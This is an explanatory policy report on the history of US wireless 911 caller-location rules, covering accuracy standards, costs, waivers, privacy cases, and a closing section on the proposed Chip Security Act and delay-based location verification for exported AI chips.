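Suppose a carrier handles 9,000 emergency calls a year from a county with flat, open land and 1,000 from a smaller, mountainous one.

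| | Calls | Within 50 meters | Within 150 meters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large county | 9,000 | 6,750 (75%) | 8,910 (99%) |
| Small county | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 600 (60%) |
| Both together | 10,000 | 6,950 (69.5%) | 9,510 (95.1%) |
| Standard of 1999 | | 67% | 95% |

The combined results pass, although the small county is far below both limits. Even if the carrier located no callers in the small county to within 50 meters, the combined share would be 67.5%, still above the first limit. A slight improvement in the large county would also raise the combined results more than fixing much of the problem in the small one.

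APCO asked the FCC in 2004 to apply the standard within each call center's area. The FCC agreed in 2007, but carriers sued and the D.C. Circuit suspended the rule. APCO and the National Emergency Number Association (NENA), which also represents the 911 profession, then accepted measuring accuracy by county, since county borders are clear and rarely change. In September 2010 the FCC adopted standards based on proposals the two groups had negotiated with large carriers. It let each carrier choose between counties and call center areas.

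Carriers using handset-based location methods had to locate 67% of calls within 50 meters and 80% within 150 meters in each county by January 2013. The 150-meter requirement rose to 90% of calls in January 2019. Carriers could exempt up to 15% of counties from the 150-meter limit because of heavy forest. Several carriers wanted the exemption to cover any difficult terrain, but APCO and NENA objected that this could exclude large cities from the limit.

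Network methods had a slower schedule, which started on January 18, 2011:

| Years after start | 67% of calls within 100 meters | 90% of calls within 300 meters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% of counties, with 70% of the population the carrier covers | No requirement |
| 3 | 70% of counties, with 80% of that population | 60% of counties, with 70% of that population |
| 5 | All counties | 70% of counties, with 80% of that population |
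| 8 | All counties | 85% of counties |

The FCC acknowledged that the new handset standard was looser in one respect, because the old rule had required carriers to locate 95% of calls within 150 meters. The carrier with the 160-meter error, which located 90% of calls within that limit, would have failed in 1999 but passed in 2019. The trade-off was probably still good for rural callers, since the 95% requirement had meant little when a carrier could average its results over a whole state.

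A carrier with a network method could still average in results from phones with assisted GPS, weighted by the share of its subscribers who had them. If its towers located 50% of calls in a county within 100 meters, GPS phones located 85%, and 60% of its subscribers had such phones, the blended result would be 71%, which passes. But the 60% was measured across all its subscribers, so the result would be too high for a county where people kept their old phones longer.

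Small carriers objected to the cost of testing. One call in a test of 20 changes the result by 5 percentage points, so a reliable result requires many more calls, and measuring accuracy by county requires a separate test in each county. The FCC replied that the carriers had not estimated the cost and could ask for individual exceptions. In 2011 it also required all new carriers to meet the handset standard, according to APCO International.

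### Moving the standard indoors

The 2010 standards applied only to outdoor tests, so a carrier could comply fully and still be unable to find many of its callers. By 2015 most 911 calls came from mobile phones, and most mobile calls came from indoors, where the usual location methods often worked badly or not at all.

The FCC's *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2015) introduced one horizontal standard for all location methods, indoors and out. Carriers had to provide either a position within 50 meters or a "dispatchable location", meaning a street address with details such as an apartment number. They had to do this for 40% of wireless 911 calls by April 2017, 50% by April 2018, 70% by April 2020 and 80% by April 2021. Smaller carriers could get more time for the last two deadlines.

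A carrier cannot calculate the location error for a real emergency call, because it does not know exactly where the caller was. The FCC therefore combines test results with data from live calls. In an industry program called the test bed, testers call from known points inside buildings in dense urban, urban, suburban and rural areas. Carriers also report which location methods they used for live calls in and around San Francisco, Chicago, Atlanta, Denver, Philadelphia and Manhattan. If a method locates 85% of test calls to within 50 meters and carriers use it for 80% of live calls, it contributes 68 percentage points toward the target.

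The result is an estimate, and its reliability depends on whether the test buildings resemble the places people call from and whether phones perform as well in everyday use as in tests.

### Finding the right door

Call centers prefer a dispatchable location because responders can go straight to it. Coordinates with a 50-meter error narrow the caller's position only to a circle 100 meters across, which in a city may contain several apartment buildings.

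In 2014 the large carriers agreed with APCO and NENA to build a National Emergency Address Database. It would have listed the addresses of indoor Wi-Fi access points and Bluetooth beacons, which are small transmitters. If a phone detected an access point listed at "12 Main Street, apartment 4B", the carrier could have sent that address with the call. A carrier that relied on this method would have needed the number of entries in each market to equal at least 25% of that market's population.

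In February 2020, the carriers abandoned the database they had promised, citing problems with testing and a lack of participation by other companies. It depended on data the carriers did not own. Cable companies supply many home access points, and their trade group had told the FCC that the data was commercially sensitive and that competitors might misuse it.

Since January 2022, carriers have had to provide a dispatchable location whenever it is technically feasible. They can sometimes do so when a customer calls over home Wi-Fi or through a small indoor cell, using the address the customer registered. That address is wrong if the customer has moved the equipment or is calling from somewhere else. In 2023 and part of 2024, the three nationwide carriers sent a dispatchable location with 310,542 calls, or 0.89% of the total. In 2020, APCO asked the FCC to require a minimum percentage, but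 the FCC refused because it thought the technology was not ready. The feasibility requirement is much weaker than a minimum percentage because each carrier can argue about what is feasible.

### Why height in meters is hard to use

Responders cannot tell from a horizontal position which floor to search. After tests in 2018, the wireless trade group CTIA proposed that carriers report height to within 5 meters for 80% of calls. The FCC chose a stricter limit in 2019. Its *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2020) requires the reported height to be within 3 meters, or roughly one floor, of the true height for 80% of indoor calls from phones that can measure height.

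The nationwide carriers had to offer this, or dispatchable location, in the 25 largest markets by April 2021 and the 50 largest by April 2023. A second FCC order, also titled *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2020), extended the requirement to the whole country by April 2025 and gave smaller carriers an extra year. The large carriers missed the first deadline and certified in June 2022 that they had met the standard.

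Some phones estimate height with a barometer, because air pressure falls with height. The pressure difference between floors is small, and weather also changes the pressure, so the phone's reading needs correction against local reference measurements.

The height sent to the call center is hard to interpret even when it is accurate. The rules require height above the ellipsoid, a smooth mathematical model of the Earth's shape that matches neither the ground nor sea level. If a call arrives with a height of 212 meters, the dispatcher must find the height of the ground at that point on the same scale, say 185 meters, and subtract it to get the caller's height above the ground, 27 meters. That is nine floors above the ground floor at 3 meters per floor, but about seven in an office building with 4-meter floors. An error of 3 meters could change either answer by about a floor.

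A horizontal error can make the calculation meaningless. If the reported position is on a slope below the building, the dispatcher subtracts the wrong ground height. NENA warned that a position could meet the 50-meter standard and give the correct floor, yet point to a building across the street.

APCO told the FCC in 2024 that few call centers had the resources even to explore how to use these heights. Much of the necessary data exists. The US Geological Survey publishes free nationwide maps of ground height at a resolution of about 10 meters, and NENA has drafted guidelines for turning height into a floor number. But thousands of call centers would each have to set up the conversion, while a few large carriers could do it for most callers.

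### The proposal of 2025 and what has happened since

On March 27, 2025, the FCC proposed to revise the standards again. The vote was unanimous, according to Communications Daily's *GPS and 911 Items Approved in Unanimous Votes by FCC* (2025). The FCC concluded that accuracy had improved significantly since 2015 but that the heights were often too imprecise or too hard to use. Under the proposal, nationwide carriers would have one year after the rules took effect, and smaller carriers two years, to start sending height above the ground as well as height above the ellipsoid. The FCC also asked whether to require an estimate of the floor.

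The FCC also proposes that each technology meet the 3-meter standard separately in dense urban, urban, suburban and rural areas. In tests that ended in May 2022, Google's and Apple's systems together met the standard for at least 80% of calls. But carriers had weighted the results by where live calls came from, and most came from the suburbs. With this weighting, a system can pass despite failing among tall buildings, where responders most need to know the floor. For example, a system might come within 3 meters for 90% of suburban and rural calls, 75% of urban calls and 55% of dense urban calls. If those areas produced 70%, 20% and 10% of calls, respectively, the weighted result would be 83.5%, and the system would pass.

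Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the systems perform now because the detailed test results are confidential. The published live-call figures show which methods carriers use but not how far off the positions are. The FCC proposed to give APCO, NENA and the association of state 911 administrators free access to the test data within 30 days of a request, though they would have to keep it confidential. They could also challenge the validation of a technology.

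The FCC asked for comments on a horizontal limit tighter than 50 meters and on deleting the old Phase II standards, which it considers obsolete. Deleting them would simplify the rules but also remove the requirement to measure outdoor accuracy by county. The current standard relies instead on the test bed and six metropolitan areas, although a call center can still ask the FCC to enforce that standard locally. Public Knowledge and EPIC, which often oppose the collection of personal data, agreed in their *APA Comments* (2025) that precise location is important in emergencies.

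The proposal appears to be still pending as of December 2026, but the FCC has approved a smaller improvement. Its *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2026), issued on May 27, allowed T-Mobile to use Europe's Galileo satellites together with GPS to locate 911 callers, as AT&T has been allowed to do since 2020. In T-Mobile's laboratory tests, accuracy and speed were about the same as with GPS alone or better. With more satellites overhead, a phone on a narrow street is more likely to receive the four signals it needs.

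## Emergency phone location: legal basis, deadlines, costs and side effects

In 1996, the FCC first ordered carriers to locate emergency callers, though Congress had not told it to. A court later struck down the broadcast flag because Congress had not given the FCC the authority to impose it. The location rule had a stronger legal basis because it applied to companies that needed FCC licenses, and Congress endorsed it in 1999.

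### The power the FCC used

The FCC's *Report and Order and Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (1996) relies on sections 301 and 303(r) of the Communications Act. Section 301 requires a federal license to transmit by radio, and section 303(r) lets the FCC make the rules it needs to carry out the act. The order also cites the act's first section, which lists "promoting safety of life and property" as a purpose of regulating communications.

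The broadcast flag was defeated by the objection that it took effect only after a transmission was over. That objection would have been hard to raise against the phone location rules, because a carrier needs licensed frequencies to operate and locates a caller while her phone is transmitting.

In 1994 the FCC asked whether to set requirements for the phones themselves, with warning labels on phones that did not comply and cut-off dates for making and selling them. Carriers and manufacturers unanimously opposed the idea. The FCC dropped it in 1996 because it expected carriers to locate callers with network equipment. The duty therefore fell on carriers alone, although many later met it by ordering phones with satellite receivers.

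The *Wireless Communications and Public Safety Act of 1999*, usually called the 911 Act, became law on October 26, 1999. It promoted 911 as the universal emergency number, which later helped the FCC defend its rule for internet telephone companies in *Nuvio*. It also encouraged wireless 911 service and state upgrades. In its *Fourth Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2000), the FCC said that Congress had "ratified and extended" the agency's work. Although this is the FCC's own description, a challenger after 1999 would have struggled to argue that the agency was acting against Congress's wishes.

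### The agreement of February 1996

The FCC's 1994 proposal had three steps. Within one year, carriers would report which tower received a 911 call. Within three years, they would estimate the phone's distance from the tower, and within five, they would give its position in three dimensions. Public safety groups wanted binding dates. Carriers generally supported the goal but opposed a fixed schedule.

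On February 12, 1996, after the comment period had closed, the trade group CTIA and three public safety groups (APCO, NENA and the association of state 911 administrators) filed a joint proposal called the Consensus Agreement. It kept the five-year date but dropped the middle step and asked for positions in only two dimensions. It also called for a way to fund the equipment that carriers and call centers would have to buy. The parties still disagreed about the deadline for the first phase. The public safety groups wanted 12 months and CTIA wanted 18. The FCC told carriers to start the work within 12 months and finish it within 18.

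The public safety groups got a fixed date, and the carriers got an easier technical target and a promise of funding. The target no longer included height, and the FCC did not limit errors in height until 2019.

The FCC departed from the agreement after a group called the Ad Hoc Alliance for Public Access to 911 complained that it would let carriers block emergency calls from phones they could not match to a paying customer. The FCC agreed that such checks were dangerous, since a carrier might ask a caller from another network for a credit card number before connecting her. It required carriers to pass on every 911 call from a phone with an identification code, and to pass on calls from other phones if the call center asked for them.

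### Who paid for the equipment

The 1996 rule applied only where a call center had asked for the data and carriers could recover their costs. The FCC left the method of recovery to state and local governments, which already funded landline 911 service in various ways. The agency saw no need to choose a method because nobody disputed that carriers should recover their costs.

The cost condition delayed the rollout. According to the D.C. Circuit's *United States Cellular Corp. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2001), the FCC found in 1999 that 27 states had passed some kind of funding law for Phase I, the stage that provides the caller's number and nearest tower, and 23 had no funding mechanism. Even in states with a law, carriers and officials argued over whether the money was enough and how to administer it. Most of the country had no Phase I service. Few governments had made any provision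 for Phase II, which provides the phone's own position and would probably cost more.

CTIA had meanwhile asked the FCC to rule that a state could not meet the condition by telling carriers to charge their own customers. The FCC instead removed the condition for carriers. It reasoned that no regulator set mobile carriers' prices, so carriers could raise them to cover the cost, as other businesses do when they must comply with a new rule. Call centers still needed a way to fund their own equipment before they could make a valid request.

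United States Cellular, the Rural Cellular Association and a small carrier called Corr Wireless sued. They relied on an earlier D.C. Circuit decision that stopped the FCC from making large long-distance companies subsidize small ones. They said the decision established that whoever causes a cost should pay it, and they argued that call centers had caused this one by asking for the data.

The court rejected the challenge on June 29, 2001. It held that call centers could not be the cause of the cost because they served the public and gained nothing for themselves. The FCC had imposed the obligation, and the phone users who benefited would pay most of the cost through their bills.

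The carriers also argued that a government may order more safety than customers want if it does not pay for it. The court called this argument "breathtaking". If it were right, the government would have to pay airlines for safety equipment and car makers for seat belts. The court said that if officials misjudged what the public wanted, the remedy was "political, not judicial". It added that a state could tax phone service by the same amount carriers would otherwise add to their prices, so the old condition would not have stopped officials from ordering too much safety.

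That answers the legal claim, but the carriers had a reasonable economic point. Legislators have to vote openly for a tax to fund a service, but customers may never learn how much of a higher phone bill comes from an FCC rule.

Rural carriers also said the change put them at a disadvantage, because they had to spread the cost over fewer customers. If the equipment to cover an area cost $1 million, a carrier with 200,000 customers there could recover the money in a year by charging each about 42 cents a month, but one with 10,000 customers would need to charge $8.33. The FCC had found too little evidence that rural costs were higher. The court accepted this finding and noted that any difference would result from serving sparsely populated areas.

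Carriers and call centers still had to divide the cost of the connection between them. Four carriers wanted their responsibility for costs to end where a call left their own switches. In 2002 the FCC confirmed that this responsibility extended to the selective router, the equipment that directs each 911 call to the right call center (Gregson, 2002, *FCC affirms E911 cost demarcation point*).

### A schedule for replacing phones

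Phase II was due to begin on October 1, 2001. Carriers that chose to locate callers through their phones also had to meet targets for selling phones that could do this. Companies with a commercial interest in the schedule disagreed about whether it was feasible. In 2000 Nokia, Motorola and Ericsson asked for a much slower one, arguing that they might not be able to design, test and make enough phones in time. SnapTrack, which developed satellite positioning for phones, at first supported some delay. After the chip maker Qualcomm bought it, the company told the FCC that the technology was ready and that only minor changes were needed.

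| | Rule of 1999 | Manufacturers' request | Rule of 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales begin | March 2001 | April 2002 | October 2001 |
| 25% of new phones | No target | April 2003 | December 2001 |
| 50% of new phones | October 2001 | April 2004 | June 2002 |
| All or nearly all new digital phones | October 2002 (95%) | April 2005 (100%) | December 2002 (100%) |
| Phones in use | "Reasonable efforts" to reach 100%, by the end of 2004 at the earliest | "Reasonable efforts", no date given | 95% by the end of 2005 |

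The FCC gave the manufacturers several extra months instead of the years they wanted. It also abolished a separate, faster schedule that applied wherever a call center had requested Phase II. Sprint had pointed out that this schedule would require it to track requests from thousands of centers and match them to customers' billing addresses, even though it sold phones through many outlets. The new sales targets applied nationwide, whether or not the local call center was ready.

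### Waivers, decrees and small carriers

The FCC had said in 1996 that it would consider waivers where a deadline was unworkable. In 2000 it gave one to VoiceStream, later T-Mobile, and refused requests from Sprint and United States Cellular. In early October 2001, just as Phase II was due to begin, it granted waivers to the other five national carriers: AT&T Wireless, Cingular, Nextel, Sprint and Verizon Wireless. The six companies, which together served more than 75% of American mobile customers, therefore each had their own Phase II schedule from the start.

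The FCC's *Revision of the Commission's Rules To Ensure Compatibility with Enhanced 911* (2003) describes the terms of the 2001 waivers. The dates in each carrier's proposed plan became as binding as FCC rules. Each carrier had to report quarterly, with a sworn statement, on whether it had met its targets. If a supplier delivered late, the carrier was still in violation, although the FCC might treat it more leniently if it had taken "concrete and timely" steps to avoid the delay.

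Cingular, Nextel and Verizon Wireless objected that this made them liable for events they could not control. The FCC denied that it had imposed strict liability and said it would still consider requests for more time. But it expected to grant them only in extraordinary circumstances, because positioning technology was now on sale and suppliers were competing to serve such large customers. It had recently given Sprint more time to meet one interim target after the company documented its efforts.

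The FCC referred AT&T Wireless and Cingular to its enforcement bureau for possible violations. Both settled in 2002 through consent decrees, in which a company accepts binding terms to end a case. They paid the US Treasury what the FCC called voluntary contributions and faced further payments if they missed their new deadlines. This gave them a financial reason to meet those deadlines, which a simple extension would not have done. T-Mobile had also negotiated a decree by July 2003.

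Small carriers got much more relief. According to the FCC's *Report to Congress on the Deployment of E-911 Phase II Services* (2005), carriers with no more than 500,000 subscribers at the end of 2001 had filed 184 requests for relief over nine years, and the FCC had granted 175 of them at least in part. It granted 99 in a single order in July 2002, which postponed these carriers' deadline to September 2003. The FCC took 275 days on average to answer a request.

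In March 2005, only ten of about 390 small carriers were known to provide Phase II location to at least one call center. The FCC did not require regular reports from small carriers, so it may have missed some that did. Others may have had no duty to start because no call center had made a valid request. Even so, these figures show that the national deadline had had little effect in many rural areas more than three years after it passed.

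Some of this relief protected callers. In remote areas, many customers used powerful three-watt analog phones that could reach distant towers. Phones with location capability were all less powerful. A farmer who replaced her old phone could have become easier to locate in town but unable to call from her fields. In December 2004 Congress required the FCC to waive the 95% target for a small carrier if strict enforcement would reduce access to emergency services. The FCC had to decide each request within 100 days.

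### The 95% target

Unlike the other targets, the target of 95% by the end of 2005 required carriers both to sell compliant phones and to get customers to replace older phones that still worked. Under the general schedule, every new digital phone had to have location capability from the end of 2002. A carrier that only just met that deadline could reach 95% three years later only if almost all of its customers with older phones had replaced them.

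In June 2005 CTIA and the Rural Cellular Association asked the FCC to suspend the deadline. They said that most of the carriers concerned would miss it, according to the FCC's *Joint Petition of CTIA and the Rural Cellular Association* (2007). Otherwise, they wanted a list of reasons that would each justify a waiver, including that more than 5% of a carrier's customers had kept the same phone for over three years, or that the carrier had reached 85%. The association of state utility regulators supported the suspension because it did not want customers to have to replace their phones.

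The petition asked that each carrier have until it reached 95% through ordinary phone replacement, so the rule would have required only what the market was already doing. APCO replied that a suspension "would be tantamount to a repeal". The FCC refused the request in May 2006, four months after the deadline, but did not release the decision until January 2007. It said it would continue to judge carriers one by one.

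The FCC's approach kept pressure on carriers that could have done more. It also made the deadline less certain than it looked, because a carrier that missed it did not know how much leniency to expect. The industry's list of conditions would have been more predictable, but some were so easy to meet that few carriers would have needed to try harder.

### Call centers that could not receive a position

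In 1996 the FCC acknowledged that its rule would work only if many state and local organizations each decided to invest in new equipment, which it could not order them to do. Carriers and 911 call centers could each wait for the other to act first, because a carrier had no duty to send callers' locations until a center asked for them, and a center that upgraded early paid for equipment it could not use until carriers sent the locations.

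The first Phase II systems started in the fall of 2001. Sprint used phones with built-in location technology in Rhode Island, and Verizon Wireless used network equipment in counties in Illinois and Indiana. The rollout elsewhere was so slow that the following spring the FCC commissioned an independent inquiry from the consultant Dale Hatfield, who published *A Report on Technical and Operational Issues*. In mid-2005, CTIA and the Rural Cellular Association said that most American communities still had no Phase II service.

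The two trade groups said customers kept their old phones mainly because few people would replace a phone to get a feature that their local call center could not use. NENA doubted this, noting that the petition itself gave many other reasons, which seemed to outweigh the state of the local center. NENA was probably right about most customers, because few would have known what equipment their call center had. But the trade groups were right that a new phone brought no benefit in an emergency if the center could not receive its position.

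Because the sales targets were nationwide, phones with location capability spread even to places where the call center was not ready. When a center did upgrade, it could immediately locate many callers. But customers in places where the center upgraded late paid for the feature years before it could help them.

### The roadmap of 2014 and the phone makers' own systems

In 2014 the four national carriers, AT&T, Sprint, T-Mobile and Verizon, negotiated a plan with APCO and NENA that they called a roadmap. Soon after they agreed on it, the FCC adopted new standards in 2015 that extended the rule to indoor calls. As in 1996, the carriers had helped to shape the terms and were less likely to fight them in court.

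The roadmap's main promise was the database of indoor addresses. The carriers abandoned it in 2020.

Apple and Google provided a substitute by building location systems into the operating systems that most phones run, so neither customers nor carriers have to install anything. The companies had already developed most of this technology for maps and other services. By 2022, most 911 calls in the six reporting cities used these systems.

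Carriers depended on cable companies for data for the database and on Apple and Google for the location systems in phones. The FCC's rule did not bind the cable companies, or Apple and Google as phone makers. Cable companies had little to gain from sharing their data, but Apple and Google wanted accurate positions for their own products.

### Did the mandate put satellite positioning into phones?

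The mandate probably brought satellite positioning to ordinary phones earlier than customer demand alone would have. In 2000 three of the largest manufacturers wanted until April 2005 to include location in every new phone, but the FCC required it by the end of 2002 from carriers that used handset methods. Without a mandate the manufacturers might have taken even longer, since they proposed their date knowing that some deadline would apply. In 2005 carriers still reported that customers saw no reason to replace phones without location, which suggests that few people chose a phone for this feature.

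The rule never required a satellite receiver, since carriers could meet it with equipment on their towers. The decrees that AT&T Wireless and Cingular signed in 2002 provided for tower equipment on one type of network. The industry also expected to make money from location. According to a dissent the FCC published in 2002, CTIA told the agency in November 2000 that "the promise of location-sensitive wireless services" would be realized if customers gave informed consent.

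Commercial demand better explains the later improvements. Someone may use a map several times a day and never call 911, so phone makers have had a constant reason to locate phones faster and more accurately. The 2015 standard then gave carriers a reason to use those locations for emergency calls. Without the standard, phones might have improved just as much while call centers still received only a rough position.

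### Selling customers' locations

Under the 911 Act, a carrier could not treat a customer as having approved the use of her call location without her "express prior authorization", as quoted by RCR Wireless News. CTIA asked the FCC to turn this into detailed rules on notice, consent and security, but the FCC refused in July 2002. The majority said that the statute was already clear and that it did not want to "artificially constrain the still-developing market for location-based services", according to the RCR article *FCC turns down CTIA's location privacy request*. Commissioner Michael Copps dissented, arguing that a clear requirement from Congress did not make rules unnecessary.

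That market developed in a way the act was meant to prevent. Until 2019 carriers sold customers' locations through intermediaries to companies that offered services such as roadside assistance. The Supreme Court's *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026) describes how a company called Securus let police officers look up phones if they uploaded a warrant or other legal authorization, and how news reports in 2018 revealed that a Missouri sheriff had obtained locations by uploading "utterly irrelevant materials".

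The FCC investigated, proposed penalties in 2020 and imposed them in 2024. The penalties were about $80 million for T-Mobile, $57 million for AT&T, $47 million for Verizon and $12 million for Sprint, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). The carriers paid and then appealed, arguing among other things that the FCC had violated the Seventh Amendment, which guarantees a jury trial in many lawsuits over money. The appeals court that heard AT&T's case agreed and canceled its penalty, while two other courts upheld the other carriers' penalties.

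On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for the FCC by eight votes to one. It held that the agency can issue such an order without a jury because the order does not actually oblige anyone to pay. A company has two choices:

1. It can pay and ask an appeals court to review the order. No jury takes part, and the court largely defers to the FCC's findings of fact.
2. It can refuse to pay. The Justice Department then has five years to sue, and must prove the whole case again to a jury if the company wants one.

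Until a company pays or loses such a suit, the FCC may not use the order against it. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the majority about the Seventh Amendment, but would have returned the carriers' money because they had paid believing they had to.

The FCC won the case, but the ruling may make its penalties harder to collect. The Congressional Research Service says more companies may now refuse to pay and wait for a suit, which the Justice Department may decide not to bring after weighing the evidence against its other priorities. A carrier might still pay to avoid an expensive trial or bad publicity. AT&T's case went back to the appeals court eight years after the news reports that led to it.

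### Police access to phone locations

Emergency phone location was linked to police surveillance from the start. A 1994 wiretap law required carriers to give officials certain call records when they had legal authority, but officials could not use one of the easier kinds of order to get a subscriber's physical location. In 1996 CTIA and the public safety groups asked the FCC to confirm that carriers could still send a caller's position to a 911 center. They argued that someone who dials 911 implicitly agrees to be found. The FCC asked the Justice Department for its opinion.

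That consent covers a single call, but a phone reveals its location all day. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that when police obtain days or months of a suspect's location records from a carrier, they conduct a search under the Constitution. The Court extended this protection on June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, which concerned only a few hours of records, as NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains.

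In May 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police identified Okello Chatrie through a geofence warrant, which orders a company to search its records for phones in a certain area at a certain time. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a six-justice majority of the Supreme Court that people keep their expectation of privacy even if they have turned on Google's location history, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Court left the appeals court to decide whether this warrant was reasonable, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026).

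The 911 mandate is only partly responsible for these uses of location. Google's records in *Chatrie* came from a commercial service that the user had opted into. Carriers would know roughly where their customers were even without the mandate, because a phone has to connect to a nearby tower to receive calls. But the mandate pushed carriers to locate phones more precisely, years before the FCC punished anyone for selling location data.

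## The proposed location mandate for AI chips

Unlike most 911 callers, someone holding a smuggled AI chip does not want to be found. The Chip Security Act began in May 2025 as a bill to put location verification into every AI chip exported from the United States. Under the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026, the Commerce Department could satisfy the bill by having inspectors count the chips, without requiring any new feature in them.

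### Export controls and diversion

The United States restricts exports of its most powerful AI chips mainly to keep them from China's military and from Chinese companies that develop advanced AI. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the controls. Exporters who need a license must tell the bureau who will use the chips and where. In December 2026 the government still allowed exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

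Diversion means a chip reaches a user or a place that its approval does not cover. For example, a front company in Malaysia might order servers for a local data center and then send them to China. The exporter's paperwork would show nothing wrong, because the illegal shipment came after the legal one.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) wrote that neither exporters nor the Commerce Department had a reliable way to know who held AI chips after export. The government therefore applied its controls "in a blanket fashion", whoever the user was. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, that smugglers were getting computers with his company's chips into China.

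Some supporters of location verification expect it to increase legal trade too. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a research group, argues in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that the United States could ship more chips to "semi-trusted" countries if it could tell whether they stayed there. Officials would have to trust the checks enough to approve sales they would otherwise refuse.

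### Measuring distance by time

The method that researchers discuss most is delay-based location verification. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes it with the help of the researcher Erich Grunewald. It uses a feature of modern graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors that do most AI work, which lets a chip prove its identity. A check has four steps:

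1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, such as a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature. A valid one shows which chip answered and that the answer is new, not a recording of an old one.
4. The server measures the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply.

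No signal can travel faster than its medium allows, so the time sets a limit on the distance. If *v* is the signal's speed and *t* is the round-trip time, then:

maximum distance = *v* × *t* / 2

The formula divides by two because the signal travels to the chip and back. In optical fiber, where *v* is about 200 kilometers per millisecond, a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 kilometers from the server.

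The chip is usually much closer than 1,000 kilometers, because cables do not run in straight lines, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to sign. If signing took 2 of the 10 milliseconds, the signal traveled for only 8 and the chip is within 800 kilometers. If the signing time is unknown, the limit has to stay at 1,000 kilometers. The server also has to allow for radio links, which would raise the limit to 1,500 kilometers because a signal travels through the air at about 300 kilometers per millisecond.

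These errors all make the chip seem farther away than it is. An operator can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than the signal can travel the distance, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is near. The 7-millisecond limit in the DTCP copy-protection system worked on the same principle.

A limit of 1,000 kilometers may be enough for export controls. Transformer gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. If the landmark is in neighboring Singapore, a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometers away at its nearest point. This holds even if the signal traveled by radio.

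The same reply would be useless in Hanoi, which is less than 150 kilometers from the Chinese border. A server there would need an answer within little more than one millisecond to show that the chip was still in Vietnam. An ordinary network connection might not be that fast even across a single city.

More landmarks give a better estimate. Suppose a second server stands 1,600 kilometers from the first and receives the chip's reply in 8 milliseconds. The chip must be within 1,000 kilometers of one server and 800 kilometers of the other. The two circles overlap in an area about 820 kilometers long and 200 kilometers across at its widest point. That narrows the search considerably, but an investigator would still need other evidence to find the building.

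Much of the technology exists. Companies already use the identity feature commercially, and researchers have demonstrated it for AI security on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Transformer. Checking the location of every exported chip would take more work, because someone would have to operate the landmarks, keep a record of each chip's key and investigate failures.

### What a missing reply means

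A fast reply clears a chip, but a slow one does not prove that the chip has moved, because network congestion can also delay replies. A server can reduce this problem by repeating the check and using the fastest result.

A missing reply is harder to interpret. Suppose a company ships 8,000 chips to a data center near Kuala Lumpur, and someone secretly sends 800 of them to China and keeps them offline. If 1% of the remaining 7,200 are switched off or under repair on a given day, the landmark will get no reply from 872 chips, including 72 that were not smuggled. A week later, most of those 72 should have replied, while the 800 still will not have. The check cannot show where the missing chips went, but it gives officials a reason to visit that data center.

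The method also depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. Anyone who extracted it could have another device answer from the approved place. An attacker might also look for flaws in the software that handles the challenge. Careful design can make such attacks difficult, but a data center's operator has physical possession of the chips and plenty of time. The chips' protections would have to withstand organized smugglers, possibly with help from a government, whereas the FCC required the broadcast flag's protections to resist only ordinary users.

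The landmark servers and the software that responds to them could create new weaknesses for lawful customers too. *Chip Wall* (Shao, 2026), a law journal note, is about the cybersecurity concerns the Chip Security Act raises. A customer that runs confidential work on its chips has reason to ask what else a remote server could read or change.

Semiconductor Engineering lists two alternatives. One is to build satellite positioning into the chip, but satellite signals often fail inside buildings such as data centers. The other is geofencing, which limits what a chip can do outside a set boundary. Geofencing could stop a smuggled chip from working instead of just revealing that it was missing. It could also disable a lawful customer's chip by mistake, which makes it much harder for foreign buyers to accept.

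### What the committee approved

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act, H.R. 3447, on March 26, 2026. The vote was 42 to 0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, from the office of the bill's sponsor, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga. He said the bill drew on technical help from the administration and "industry feedback", according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

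The bill's main provision requires Commerce, within one year of the bill becoming law, to mandate that every covered chip sent to a foreign country, or transferred within one, be "secured by a chip security mechanism". The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern".

Huizenga repeated most of this wording in an amendment he offered to the annual defense bill in June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33 Offered by Mr. Huizenga of Michigan* (2026) covers advanced chips, and computers containing them, that companies design or market for data centers. It excludes ordinary central processors and chips that mainly route network traffic. The destinations of concern are countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, and any others that Commerce adds.

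The amendment gives Commerce a choice of mechanisms:

| Mechanism | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Audit or inventory | Someone periodically checks the chips at the approved site | Chips can leave between visits |
| Attestation | A US company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce trusts confirms that all chips are accounted for | Depends on the honesty and control of whoever signs |
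| Location signal | The chip answers a trusted landmark server | Gives only a region; silence is ambiguous |
| Another method or a combination | Commerce decides that it can show "with significant confidence" that no illegal diversion occurred | Depends on Commerce's judgment |

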